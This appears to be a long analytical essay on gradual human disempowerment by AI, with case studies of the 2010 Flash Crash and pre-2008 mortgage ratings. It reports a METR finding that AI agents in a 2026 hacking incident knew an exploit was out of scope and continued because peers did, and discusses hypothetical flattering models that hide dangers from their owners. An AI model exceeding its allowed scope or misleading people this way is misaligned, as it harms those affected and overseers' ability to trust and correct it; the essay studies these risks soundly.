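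Greenblatt also worked out a case in which alignment is not solved. Suppose B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and spends one month making its AI safe. B then wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. If the safety work has a 50 percent chance of success, the probability that B wins and stays in control is 1/6, compared with 1/2 if its AI had been safe without extra work. Greenblatt counted this as the familiar danger of misaligned AI, not as gradual disempowerment. He also thought B would face the delay only once, and suspected that his opponent expected it to recur forever. If it did, even small delays would eventually eliminate the careful teams.

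A version of this competition could begin before AI systems run anything alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams work faster but their output reflects human values less well, they will keep winning, and important work will move away from those values as a result.

Duvenaud granted that aligned AI would look for a way out of such traps, but he thought the outcome depended on how hard it was to coordinate. If it was very hard, "we might walk into a trap with eyes wide open". In a separate discussion, one of the paper's authors was unsure whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter. In an arms race, brilliant AI diplomats might reach a settlement, or they might race to make threats they could not withdraw. The author compared humanity's future to that of monkeys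 who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human advocates, who see exactly what is happening but slowly lose influence to people with other priorities. Eventually, even the monkeys with investments have to sell the forest.

In a separate post, Kulveit wrote that he thought giving everyone a personally aligned AI representative would help but not solve the problem. Corporations and states would have AI representatives too, and could pay for better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but those lawyers are still human. In future, a person's cheap model might face the most expensive one on the market. A company's AI systems could also share information and act together more easily than millions of personal ones with different aims. Kulveit concluded that people would still need something like a state aligned with empowering its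 citizens.

A commenter on Greenblatt's proposals predicted that a citizen's weaker model would be convinced of whatever the government's stronger systems argued for. This is worse than losing an argument in court, because a model that had correctly concluded that something was wrong might sincerely abandon that conclusion, and an inspector who examined it afterwards would find no warning.

### Honest advice that nobody sells

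Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled seizures of power, extended the case for advisers in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He found it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose power if alignment were solved. He argued that they would want truthful AI, be able to get it, and learn from it what was coming. There would be few of them, they would deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them make agreements. Davidson guessed that a future in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment was about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thought people could wait and respond to a gradual problem as it emerged, with help from far better AI.

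He then tried to build the best case against his own view. In his scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, so companies sell it. Truthful systems make the companies look bad, so the companies stop offering them on certain topics. A company doesn't want to admit this even internally, so its own staff and owners lose access to truthful AI too. The systems remain accurate wherever people can check them but play down dangers far in the future. A minority still sees what is happening, but others take its warnings as attacks.

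Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, because truthfulness on checkable questions might carry over to uncheckable ones, employees would have strong reasons to want honest answers, and companies could run truthful models for their own use. In his scenario, the flattering models might represent the danger internally without reporting it, or their training might have left them with no settled view on a subject that customers dislike. Only experiments on the models' internals could distinguish these two possibilities.

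Kulveit answered Davidson that formal power often stops being real power. For example, Britain's tax authority descends from officials who collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century. It still works in the king's name, but he no longer has much say over the money. Kulveit expected that if a government's AI systems served the state as a whole, officials would end up approving whatever the systems decided. If the systems served the president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship, and he expected both the state and its citizens to fight that.

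One commenter objected that British kings had not lost their power quietly. Charles I resisted Parliament and was executed, and James II resisted and was deposed. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud also used the monarchy as an example, along with the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution the aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but most of the new wealth still went to other people. In both histories the losers were well informed. The kings' resistance suggests that people who notice they are losing power will at least fight, but the aristocrats' experience suggests that they may see no particular moment at which to start.

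### Could a capable model miss it?

Nearly all of these rejoinders allow that some AI system could work out what was going wrong. One exception came from a commenter trying to reconstruct Kulveit's position, who suggested that companies trying to build human-level AI may not produce something that excels at everything. Commercial pressure may favor systems that lack certain abilities, including those needed for messy problems that are hard to learn to solve from existing data or with current training methods. Understanding gradual disempowerment could be one of these problems. Davidson briefly considered a similar possibility, that even superintelligent AI might be unable to tell where events were leading.

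The same commenter described the opposing view that if an AI as capable as people in every field can't notice the problem and tell everyone to stop, then people can't notice it either, and there is little point in worrying about it. That follows from the definition of such an AI, but a system can be good enough to run a company without meeting the definition. Any model trained on the paper can describe the scenario in general terms. Judging whether a particular country is ten years into it is much harder, and developers have few scored examples for teaching a model to do that.

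Duvenaud is working on a possible remedy. With Alec Radford, one of the creators of the GPT models, and others, he is training a language model only on text written up to about 1930. The researchers can then test how well it predicts headlines from 1940, improve their method, and apply it to a model trained on text up to 2025 to forecast 2035. This would let them measure the accuracy of long-range social forecasting. However, every economy before 1940 needed human labor, so a method that passes the test might still fail to predict the change that matters most here, which is an economy that no longer needs it.

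A system can also go wrong because of the data it receives. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) recounts how Ensign and colleagues showed this in 2018 for predictive policing. Software sends more police to a district, the police observe more crime there, and the software uses those observations to send still more. This can happen even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. Better reasoning would help only if the software also accounted for where nobody had been looking.

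Pooling the systems' information would not help with either problem. Like Clifton's military systems, systems that can't recognize slow social failure lack the skill, and in the policing case some of the evidence was never collected.

### Aligned parts and the whole they make

The research published in 2026 is mostly about whether aligned systems produce an aligned society. Großmann argues that they do not, because alignment "does not compose". Even if each system meets its specification, somebody has to establish alignment again for the group, and again when the group deals with people, institutions and changing incentives.

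Großmann cites several experiments in support. De Marzo and colleagues gave agents default opinions and found that pressure to conform could drive a population to the opposite opinion. Shen and colleagues built organizations out of models trained to follow the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The organizations achieved business goals more effectively than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing only the order in which agents interacted substantially changed the group's decisions. Großmann notes that none of this work shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. As he describes them, the experiments also measure what groups decide, so they don't show whether any agent recognized that the group had gone wrong.

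METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It found that agents recognized the attack was not intended and took part anyway. One said the exploit was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". At least one agent therefore knew of the problem, and anyone reading its output could have found the evidence.

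A group has distributed knowledge that a measure has failed if even one member knows it, whereas one aligned member does not make a group aligned. Großmann's argument therefore gives little support to the idea that no single system would know. His point about changing values is a bigger problem for an adviser. AI may shift the preferences and norms by which people judge it, for instance by making them more comfortable with machines that act on their own. An adviser that compared results with what people currently want might then correctly report no gap, even though the same people would have objected to those results ten years earlier.

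In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow the process. In his reading, the society in their scenario slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, as if it never reflected on its own condition. He expects social conflict over AI well before that point, possibly set off by the mere prospect of very powerful systems.

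People could mount this resistance without an AI adviser, but they might misjudge what is happening. Jedlička stresses that people respond to their interpretation of events, as when customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. A society could revolt against AI that was serving it well, or stay calm because misleading figures looked good. Still, a public that constantly argues about AI is more likely to ask the questions that Greenblatt's advisers are supposed to answer.

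The timing of a warning matters less than whether people can still act on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to ever restore it. Many reasonable decisions to delegate can together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and revise goals. A warning that came twenty years late could therefore be more useful in a country where those institutions still worked than an early warning in a country that had already dismantled them.

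## The 2010 Flash Crash, when trading volume stopped measuring liquidity

The Flash Crash left records of every trade, whereas the Production Web and gradual disempowerment are scenarios, and nobody can check what information the systems in them had. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, with no news to explain it. The Dow Jones Industrial Average lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. According to US regulators, one very large sale triggered the crash. The program that carried out the sale used trading volume as a proxy for liquidity, the market's capacity to absorb sales without a large fall in price.

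### The sell program and the volume loop

The contracts sold were E-mini futures, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Each was worth roughly $50,000 and traded only on an electronic exchange run by CME Group in Chicago. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the crash together. Most of the figures that follow come from FOW's trade-press article *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which quotes their report at length.

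By 2:30 p.m. in New York, worries about a European government default had pushed the Dow down about 2.5 percent. Standing offers to buy E-minis in the exchange's order book had shrunk from $6 billion that morning to about $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company that the press identified as Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge against further losses. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. It took about 20 minutes, whereas a sale at least as large that the company had made within the previous year, with people handling part of it, took five hours.

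Selling a fixed share of volume makes sense as long as high volume means many buyers. CME Group (2010) defended the method as "designed to dynamically adapt to market liquidity". But that afternoon, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell constantly and hold very little for long. At first they bought some of what the fund and others were selling, building up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they normally hold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, competing with the fund for the remaining buyers, and the price fell about 3 percent. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

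Then the high-frequency traders began rapidly passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which regulators called a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7 percent. Standing offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, a set of slides by the economist Pete Kyle, describes a loop in which the surge in volume sped up the program, because it sold a share of volume, and probably increased its effect on the price.

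At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to climb. A 2014 version of *The Flash Crash*, a study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, puts the fall at 5.1 percent in 13 minutes and the rise at 6.4 percent over the next 23.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the loop can run away. Suppose other trading contributes a steady 10,000 contracts a minute, and investors who intend to keep what they buy will take 1,000 a minute. The program sells 9 percent of the previous minute's volume. Each contract it sells changes hands m times within the minute, so

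next minute's sales = 0.09 × (10,000 + m × this minute's sales).

| Minute | Program sells (m = 1) | Total volume (m = 1) | Program sells (m = 15) | Total volume (m = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 10,900 | 900 | 23,500 |
| 2 | 981 | 10,981 | 2,115 | 41,725 |
| 3 | 988 | 10,988 | 3,755 | 66,329 |
| 4 | 989 | 10,989 | 5,970 | 99,544 |

If each contract changes hands once, sales level off at 989 a minute, which the investors can absorb. If each changes hands 15 times, the program is soon selling almost six times what they will take, although nothing about the investors has changed. Sales keep growing once the number of times each contract changes hands, m, exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11. The real loop was weaker because most of the extra volume that afternoon did not come from the fund's own contracts.

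### The dispute over the cause

CME Group objected to the focus on the fund, pointing out that it accounted for less than 5 percent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. Both points are consistent with the regulators' figures. A program that sells 9 percent of the previous minute's volume will account for only 4.5 percent of the current minute's if volume has doubled. The regulators also found that the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, which left 40,000 to sell during the recovery.

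The exchange's 5 percent figure understates the fund's role because it is a share of total volume, which back-and-forth trading had inflated and which the fund's program had also wrongly relied on. The regulators also counted net sales by investors who were reducing their holdings rather than trading in and out. Between 2:32 and 2:45 these came to about 80,000 contracts, and the fund's 35,000 were over 40 percent of that. Investors on the other side bought about 50,000.

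Its point about the recovery is harder to answer. The program sold 35,000 contracts during the 13-minute fall, or about 2,700 a minute. It then sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes, more than twice as fast, yet prices rose. Heavy selling was evidently not enough to bring the market down once buyers had returned.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined the high-frequency traders' part in the crash using confidential records that identify the account behind each trade. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much they traded and how much they held, and classed the 16 most active middlemen as high-frequency traders. In the 2014 version of their paper, they concluded that these firms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by taking the last contracts available at a price just before the price moved. In the final version, published in 2017, they found that the firms did not change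 how they traded when prices fell. The firms' combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days studied. They could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts, and their trading volume did not show this.

Eric Hunsader, head of the market data firm Nanex, told Euromoney's *Securities trading* that the fund was a red herring. He blamed a trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds, which he said broke through ten levels of standing offers and set off a flood of data that overwhelmed other systems.

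In 2015, the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel before they are filled. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), whose paper is also called *The Flash Crash*, thought it highly unlikely that he had caused it. His orders sat far from the current price, and they found little or no relationship between imbalances that deep in the order book and later prices. They considered the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data, but warned that nobody can rerun the day or inspect the programs that were trading. They wrote that in such a fragile market, any of millions of actions might have set off the fall.

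*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) offers a different mechanism. Normally, arbitrageurs buy in one market and sell in another when prices diverge, so a large seller in Chicago can in effect reach buyers in New York. The paper presents suggestive evidence that this link broke down, which left the fund dependent on local buyers. The fund's program would have had no way to take this into account. None of these rival explanations requires volume to have remained a good guide to liquidity, so we can be more confident that the two diverged than about why.

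### Where the evidence lay

Much of the evidence was public. The exchange broadcast the size and price of every completed trade, along with the standing orders at ten price steps on either side of the last trade. A single observer with this feed could have seen volume soaring while offers to buy disappeared, and could have concluded without anyone else's information that the market could not absorb much more selling.

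Information about why volume was high was more scattered, because the exchange did not publish traders' identities. From outside, 27,000 contracts going to thousands of investors looked the same as 27,000 contracts circulating among a handful of firms. Each high-frequency firm knew that it had kept almost none of the contracts it bought, but not that the others were doing the same. CME Group stressed that the total size of the fund's order was also private. Other traders therefore couldn't tell that much of the selling was one company's hedge, with a fixed total, and not a reaction to news.

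According to INSEAD Knowledge's summary of research by Menkveld and Yueshen, share prices stopped lining up across trading venues just before the crash, and the first stocks to show this were the first to crash. A trader who watched only one venue would have missed this clue.

The exchange's records linked every trade to an account, so they contained the whole pattern of circular trading. But the law restricted who could see them. In a statement about the Sarao case, CME Group (2015) said it could not release information about any individual's trading. Researchers had access only until the CFTC closed the relevant data to academics, after Kirilenko and colleagues published their first results.

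### What the programs and the traders made of it

According to the regulators, the fund's program took one input from the market, the previous minute's volume. It did not track price or standing offers to buy, so it could not have represented the gap between volume and liquidity. Someone reading its code would have found the weakness in the rule but could not have told that the rule was failing.

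The high-frequency traders' programs are harder to judge because outsiders have never seen their code. These traders were much more likely than slower middlemen to take the last 100 contracts at a price before it moved. This suggests that their programs tracked how many offers remained, at least at the nearest price and for the next fraction of a second, because doing so was profitable. Whether the market could absorb the fund's whole sale did not matter to a firm that planned to exit its position within moments. The high-frequency traders kept the same trading pattern throughout the crash, while the slower middlemen changed theirs. This is weak evidence about what either group's software encoded, because a program can detect a danger without changing how it trades.

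Of the programs involved, the exchange's safeguard came closest to measuring liquidity. It paused trading when a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise have moved the price by more than six index points, a sign that too few buyers were left. It did not estimate whether volume was misleading. A check on something closer to the real outcome can therefore stop the damage even if no part of the system has identified what went wrong.

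Human decisions played a part mainly in the market for individual shares, where a second, more uneven crisis began at about 2:45. The sudden price moves had caused some firms' automated systems to shut down, and their staff had to decide whether to resume trading. According to the joint report, they considered whether the prices might be the result of bad data, how much risk they were carrying, whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades, and whether their systems could handle the traffic. Some feared "a cataclysmic event of which they were not yet aware". Many widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, offered to trade less, or stopped bidding altogether.

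These traders quickly noticed that something was badly wrong, but they suspected faulty data or terrible news, not that heavy trading had hidden a shortage of buyers. Each withdrawal was reasonable for the firm that made it, but together they removed the market's remaining offers. Accenture shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes, because the only bids left were token ones that market makers had posted to meet a formal duty to quote prices. A minute later, the shares were back at $39.51.

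The suspicion of bad data may have been partly right. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large fund tracking the S&P 500 arrived later and later during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began labeling these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. They could not yet say whether the delays frightened traders away or only resulted from the frantic trading. The regulators did not consider data delays the main factor.

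No one seems to have told the fund in time that its measure had failed. The program kept selling until 2:51, well into the recovery. The regulators' staff, who could combine the account records with interviews, identified the failure afterwards. They published preliminary findings on 18 May and the full report on 30 September, almost five months after the crash, warning that high volume is not necessarily a reliable sign of liquidity in volatile markets.

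The crash fits part of the numbered argument drawn from the Production Web, because programs that tracked only what their own tasks required produced a gap that the main seller's program could not represent. But it is a poor test of whether capable models would miss such a gap. The seller's program followed a fixed rule and could not have used the public order book, however clearly the book showed the danger. A capable model with the same feed and an instruction to sell without driving down the price would have had good reason to check the order book.

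The crash also differs from gradual loss of control in its speed. People had almost no time in thirteen minutes to compare what they were seeing, while drift over ten years would give them plenty. But the rebound quickly and publicly showed that the low prices had been wrong, and there may never be such a sign when an institution slowly stops serving people.

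## US mortgage ratings before 2008, when some people knew and the system did not

Unlike in the Flash Crash, people had years to notice that US mortgage ratings had failed as a measure. Between 2000 and 2007, credit rating agencies rated trillions of dollars of mortgage securities as almost perfectly safe while lenders relaxed their standards. The people involved included underwriters, auditors and economists, who could read a loan file and ask what it meant. If capable agents inside institutions notice when a measure fails, some of these people should have noticed.

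### How a rating came to stand for safety

A credit rating grades how likely a bond is to pay what it promises. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominated the business. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff report *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), Moody's top grade, AAA, was supposed to mean that an investor could expect to lose less than $16 over five years on a $1 million bond. The rating was a proxy for the outcome people cared about, which was whether the bonds would pay.

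To make mortgage bonds, a bank bought thousands of home loans and sold claims on the borrowers' payments. It divided the claims into layers, and losses hit the bottom layer first. In a typical layout, the top 80 percent was rated AAA, the next 15 percent AA or A, the next 3 percent BBB, and the last 2 percent lower still or not at all. The AAA layer therefore lost nothing until losses passed 20 percent of the pool. The BBB layers had become hard to sell, so banks bought them from many pools and divided those into layers too, creating collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). One banker told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that with CDOs the banks "created the investor". About 76 percent of a typical CDO of this kind was rated AAA, although the layers used to build it were all rated BBB.

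Whether this made anything safer depended on how often defaults happened together. The staff report gives an example with two bonds, each with a 50 percent chance of paying nothing, and two claims on them, one of which gets paid first. The first claim fails only if both bonds fail. If the bonds are independent, the probability of that is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. If they always fail together, it is 50 percent, and the first claim is no safer than the bonds. In the typical layout, a 5 percent loss on the mortgages would wipe out the BBB layer. If that happened in every pool at once, a CDO built from BBB layers would be worthless, including its AAA part.

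Nearly everyone acted on the ratings. US rules required banks to hold five times as much capital against BBB mortgage securities as against AAA ones, and other rules kept money market funds and pension funds from buying low-rated securities. Most investors could not get data on individual loans, so they relied on the rating. The banks that issued the bonds chose and paid the rating agencies and assembled pools of loans to get the grades they wanted, and lenders made whatever loans those banks would buy.

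The agencies did not check individual loans either. Moody's estimated a pool's losses from summary data such as borrowers' credit scores and the size of each loan relative to the house's value. In 2003 it introduced a model for higher-quality mortgages that ran each loan through 1,250 economic scenarios, in which house prices rose by about 4 percent a year on average. It did not start using a similar model for subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak credit, until late 2006. To rate a CDO, Moody's took default rates from the ratings of the bonds inside it, so any mistake in the bonds' ratings carried over into the CDO's rating.

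House prices then fell 31 percent from their peak by early 2009. More than 80 percent of the BBB mortgage bonds that Moody's had rated in 2006 failed to make promised payments of principal, as did just under 10 percent of the AAA ones. About 80 percent of AAA-rated CDO bonds from the same year failed.

### What Clayton Holdings found

Before buying loans, many banks hired Clayton Holdings, the largest US firm that reviewed mortgage files for buyers. Clayton compared a sample of the loans with the lender's guidelines and any extra rules the bank had set. Manal Mehta's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010) reproduces a hearing at which Keith Johnson, Clayton's former president, and Vicki Beal, a senior vice president, discussed the results. From January 2006 to June 2007, Clayton reviewed about 911,000 loans. Of these, 54 percent met the guidelines, and 18 percent fell short but had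 a compensating strength, such as a borrower with substantial savings. The other 28 percent failed. Banks accepted 39 percent of the failed loans anyway, or 11 percent of all the loans reviewed.

The loans that nobody reviewed mattered more than the waivers. Suppose a bank is buying 1,000 loans and Clayton reviews a random 100. At the average rates, 28 fail, and the bank rejects 17 of those and accepts the other 11. The 900 unreviewed loans contain about 252 more that would have failed. The bank therefore buys 983 loans, of which 263, or about 27 percent, don't meet the guidelines. The review has barely changed the pool, although the bank now has good evidence of what is in it.

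Fremont Investment & Loan, a subprime lender, kept putting a rejected loan into new pools until buyers had rejected it three times, according to *All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 final report. If each buyer reviews a random tenth of the loans, a given loan has a one in a thousand chance of being caught three times in a row.

Beal (2010), in *Testimony of Vicki Beal*, explained that banks sometimes picked the loans they most suspected and generally didn't tell Clayton when they had, so the failure rate may overstate the problem in the unreviewed loans. A failed loan was also not necessarily a bad one, because some failures were trivial, such as a credit score of 640 where the guideline required 650. Deutsche Bank accepted half of the loans that failed, but its unusually strict rules had also caused more loans to fail.

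A passing grade was just as hard to interpret, because lenders had been loosening their guidelines and a risky loan could now pass. Johnson recalled that when he bought loans in the 1980s, a reviewer told him whether a loan was good or bad. By 2006, reviewers checked whether it met the lender's guideline, even an "ugly" one. Clayton's grades were a proxy for safe lending, and the lenders set the guidelines behind them.

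Clayton reviewed loans from dozens of lenders, but its reports belonged to the banks that paid for them, and it didn't know which loans ended up in securities. Johnson said the firm could not produce an overall report until 2007. The 54 percent pass rate alarmed him when he saw it.

He also testified that Clayton had offered its system for tracking these failures to S&P and Fitch in 2006 and to Moody's in 2007. He said all three thought it would be wonderful to have, but none adopted it, because Clayton's work covered only part of the market and because, if only one agency had used the data, banks would have taken their business to a less strict competitor.

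A week after the hearing, Clayton disputed this in a letter to the commission, which The Huffington Post obtained. The company wrote that it had never shown the agencies any client data, that the meetings were sales pitches, and that it discussed changes to loan reviews with them only after the market had collapsed. The newspaper replied that Johnson had never claimed to hand over client reports, although according to the commission's final report he shared some of the company's results. It is therefore uncertain how much the agencies learned about the loans, but they did learn that more information was available, and they declined it.

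### Whether prices could pool what people knew

Clayton's findings did not reach investors through the ratings or the bonds' sales documents, but might have reached them through prices. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that a good economic system has to use knowledge scattered among its members, and that prices make this possible. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers use less of it, even though most of them never find out why. Likewise, people who knew about bad mortgages could have sold the bonds or bet against them, which would have lowered the price even if no trader knew everything.

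Later research worked out when markets can do this. *Computation in a Distributed Information Market* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues, 2004) studies a market in which each trader privately sees one bit and a security pays $1 if the bits satisfy some rule. In each round, all traders bid what they think the security is worth, the average bid becomes the public price, and the traders update their beliefs. If the security pays when an odd number of bits are 1, and each bit is set by a fair coin flip, the price stays at 50 cents even though the traders' bits together determine the payoff.

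The threshold rule with four bits works much better. Traders bid 50 cents if they see a 1 and 12.5 cents if they see a 0. If there are three 1s, the first price is about 41 cents. No other number of 1s produces that price, so everyone learns that there are three, and the next price is $1.

Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that under every weighted threshold rule, the price always reaches the right answer, whatever beliefs the traders start with, in at most as many rounds as there are bits. Such a rule gives each bit a weight, adds up the weights of the bits that are 1, and pays if the total reaches a fixed level. For any other rule, some starting beliefs leave the price stuck before it reaches the right answer.

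Their traders always bid honestly. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, let traders hide what they know for as long as it suits them. He found that prices still end up reflecting everyone's pooled information if the security is "separable", which roughly means that whenever its value is uncertain, at least one trader may have information that would change the estimate. A security is separable if its value is a sum of the traders' signals, or rises or falls steadily with such a sum. A security that is not separable can trade at the wrong price indefinitely.

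Both results assume that the people with the information trade on it. Clayton didn't trade, and its clients were in the business of selling the bonds. Mortgage bonds otherwise look like the favorable case, because a pool's loss is the sum of the losses on its loans and each layer pays less as that sum grows, so bad news about any loan counts against the bonds.

Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) found in theory and in an experiment that trading even separable securities can fail to pool information if some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike that kind of uncertainty. But Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, showed that trading nearly any security pools information once traders can buy extra information cheaply enough. Mortgage investors mostly could not do this. The legal scholar Kurt Eggert told the commission's hearing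 that investors who asked for details of the loans heard, in essence, "take it or leave it".

The cost of insuring mortgage bonds provides a rough check on their ratings. In January 2006, the data company Markit launched the ABX, a family of indices based on this cost. Each index started at 100 and fell as insurance became more expensive. The commission's staff dated the first noticeable falls in the lower-rated indices to February 2007, more than a year after the launch. On 27 February, the index for BBB bonds backed by recent loans stood at 67.13. Moody's did not downgrade large numbers of such bonds until October. The AAA indices first fell significantly in August 2007, but Moody's downgraded hardly any AAA mortgage bonds until the middle of 2008.

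Prices therefore fell many months before the ratings did. But they gave little warning during 2006, when banks were already accepting loans that had failed Clayton's review. By the time the index fell, house prices were about 2 percent below their peak, and Moody's had published a report on the rise in early defaults. Traders may have been reacting only to public news, so the index's fall is weak evidence that the market had pooled anyone's private knowledge.

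### Who drew the conclusion and whom they told

Several people who worked with the loans concluded that something was badly wrong and told their employers. At New Century, once the second-largest subprime lender, quality-assurance staff found severe errors in the loans, including signs of predatory lending. An executive recommended removing their results from the company's performance statistics, and the company later dissolved their department. When internal auditors rated loan production unsatisfactory in seven of nine reviews, the head of the lending subsidiary cut their budget. Richard Bowen, who supervised checks on the loans Citigroup bought, repeatedly warned executives about their quality. A fraud analyst at Wells Fargo said the bank funded at least half the loans she had flagged.

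New Century's case suggests that honest advisers would not be enough. The company had people whose job was to detect the problem, and they reported it to managers who could have stopped it, but the managers got rid of the reports.

Most of these employees had concluded that their own company was making or buying bad loans. Some people went further and concluded that AAA ratings across the market were wrong. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Madness* recounts that the investment firm PIMCO stopped managing new CDOs, and that one of its managing directors told an industry conference that the agencies' methods were not strict enough. The evidence about what people inside the agencies believed is less clear. A US Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that analysts at Moody's and S&P were aware of poor loans and lax lending standards, but they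 may still have believed that the top layers would survive.

Public warnings accomplished little. Chris Swecker, an FBI assistant director, told Congress that unrestrained mortgage fraud would endanger financial institutions, but his requests for more money to fight it failed. Eggert said that when some investors grew suspicious, Wall Street looked for others who hadn't caught on.

Incentives explain much of this. The Senate report concluded that accurate ratings would have slowed the market and reduced the agencies' own profits. Johnson thought banks accepted failed loans because a lender that faced too many rejections would sell to a competing bank. The best evidence is that banks reacted more firmly to the Clayton findings that could cost them money. Clayton also checked whether loans broke consumer protection law, and banks could be liable for those that did. Johnson testified that most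 clients refused to buy such loans but would negotiate over failures of credit quality.

The agencies also faced a problem like that of Critch's company boards, each of which would have liked the others to slow down. An agency would lose business if it alone demanded better data, but not if its rivals did the same. In 2007, after what Johnson called the attorney general's involvement, all three agencies said they would require independent reviews.

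Much of this testimony dates from 2010, when witnesses had good reason to remember being worried. Clayton's grades and New Century's audits are more reliable on this point because they date from before the collapse.

### A shared mistake about house prices

On another view, the main error was a belief that almost everyone shared, and hidden information about loans mattered much less. As long as house prices rose, a borrower who couldn't pay could refinance or sell, so even a careless loan would probably be repaid. Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had no bonds to sell or fees to protect. In an internal memo, they acknowledged that houses might be overvalued, but argued that even a large fall in prices would not cause widespread defaults, since many borrowers owned a large share of their homes, and that the financial system had enough capital to cope.

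The numbers largely support this view. In one of Moody's sample pools, raising the average loan by 10 percentage points of the house's value increased expected losses from 2.96 to 4.76 percent. An inflated appraisal could hide an error of that size. But a 31 percent fall in house prices raises a loan from 80 to 116 percent of the house's value, an increase of 36 points, whether or not the loan was made honestly. It also makes loans default together, which the CDOs could not withstand.

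If this was the main error, pooling everyone's loan files would not have corrected it, just as pooling would not have helped Clifton's military systems. But loan quality and house prices were connected. Richard Brown, chief economist of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, warned during the boom that easy credit might be driving up prices and could lead to a bust. Anyone who knew how far lending standards had fallen therefore had a reason to doubt that prices would hold. Falling prices also don't easily explain why an abnormal number of borrowers stopped paying within three months of taking out their loans. The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the crisis avoidable and blamed people who ignored warnings, not "computer models gone haywire", though four members dissented, as Rusch noted. The belief about prices probably explains most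 of the size of the losses, but not the dissolved audit department or the agencies' refusal of better data.

Not everyone shared the belief. In October 2006, Mark Zandi, chief economist of a Moody's subsidiary separate from the unit that rated mortgage bonds, forecast that national house prices would probably fall in 2007 for the first time since the Great Depression. In March 2007, Moody's presented a hypothetical case in which a tenth of the subprime bonds held by CDOs defaulted immediately and the rest dropped four grades. In that case, it would have had to downgrade every layer of a CDO made up entirely of such bonds. Four weeks later, Moody's wrote that it did not expect many downgrades of mortgage bonds rated A or higher unless losses far exceeded its forecast. It kept giving AAA ratings to new CDOs even after the first mass downgrades in July.

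## AI coding of hospital bills in the United States, 2023 to 2026

AI systems now help write the records that determine what American hospitals earn, and other AI systems check the resulting claims. Insurers say these records increasingly exaggerate how sick patients are, while hospitals say the records have become more accurate.

### How recorded illness sets the price

US insurers mostly pay hospitals one price for each admission. Coders translate the patient's record into standard diagnosis codes, which place the admission in a diagnosis-related group (DRG) with its own price. Many DRGs come in tiers. An admission moves to a higher tier if the record includes a secondary diagnosis that counts as a complication or an additional illness, such as kidney disease in a patient admitted for a stroke. The higher price is supposed to cover the extra care a sicker patient needs.

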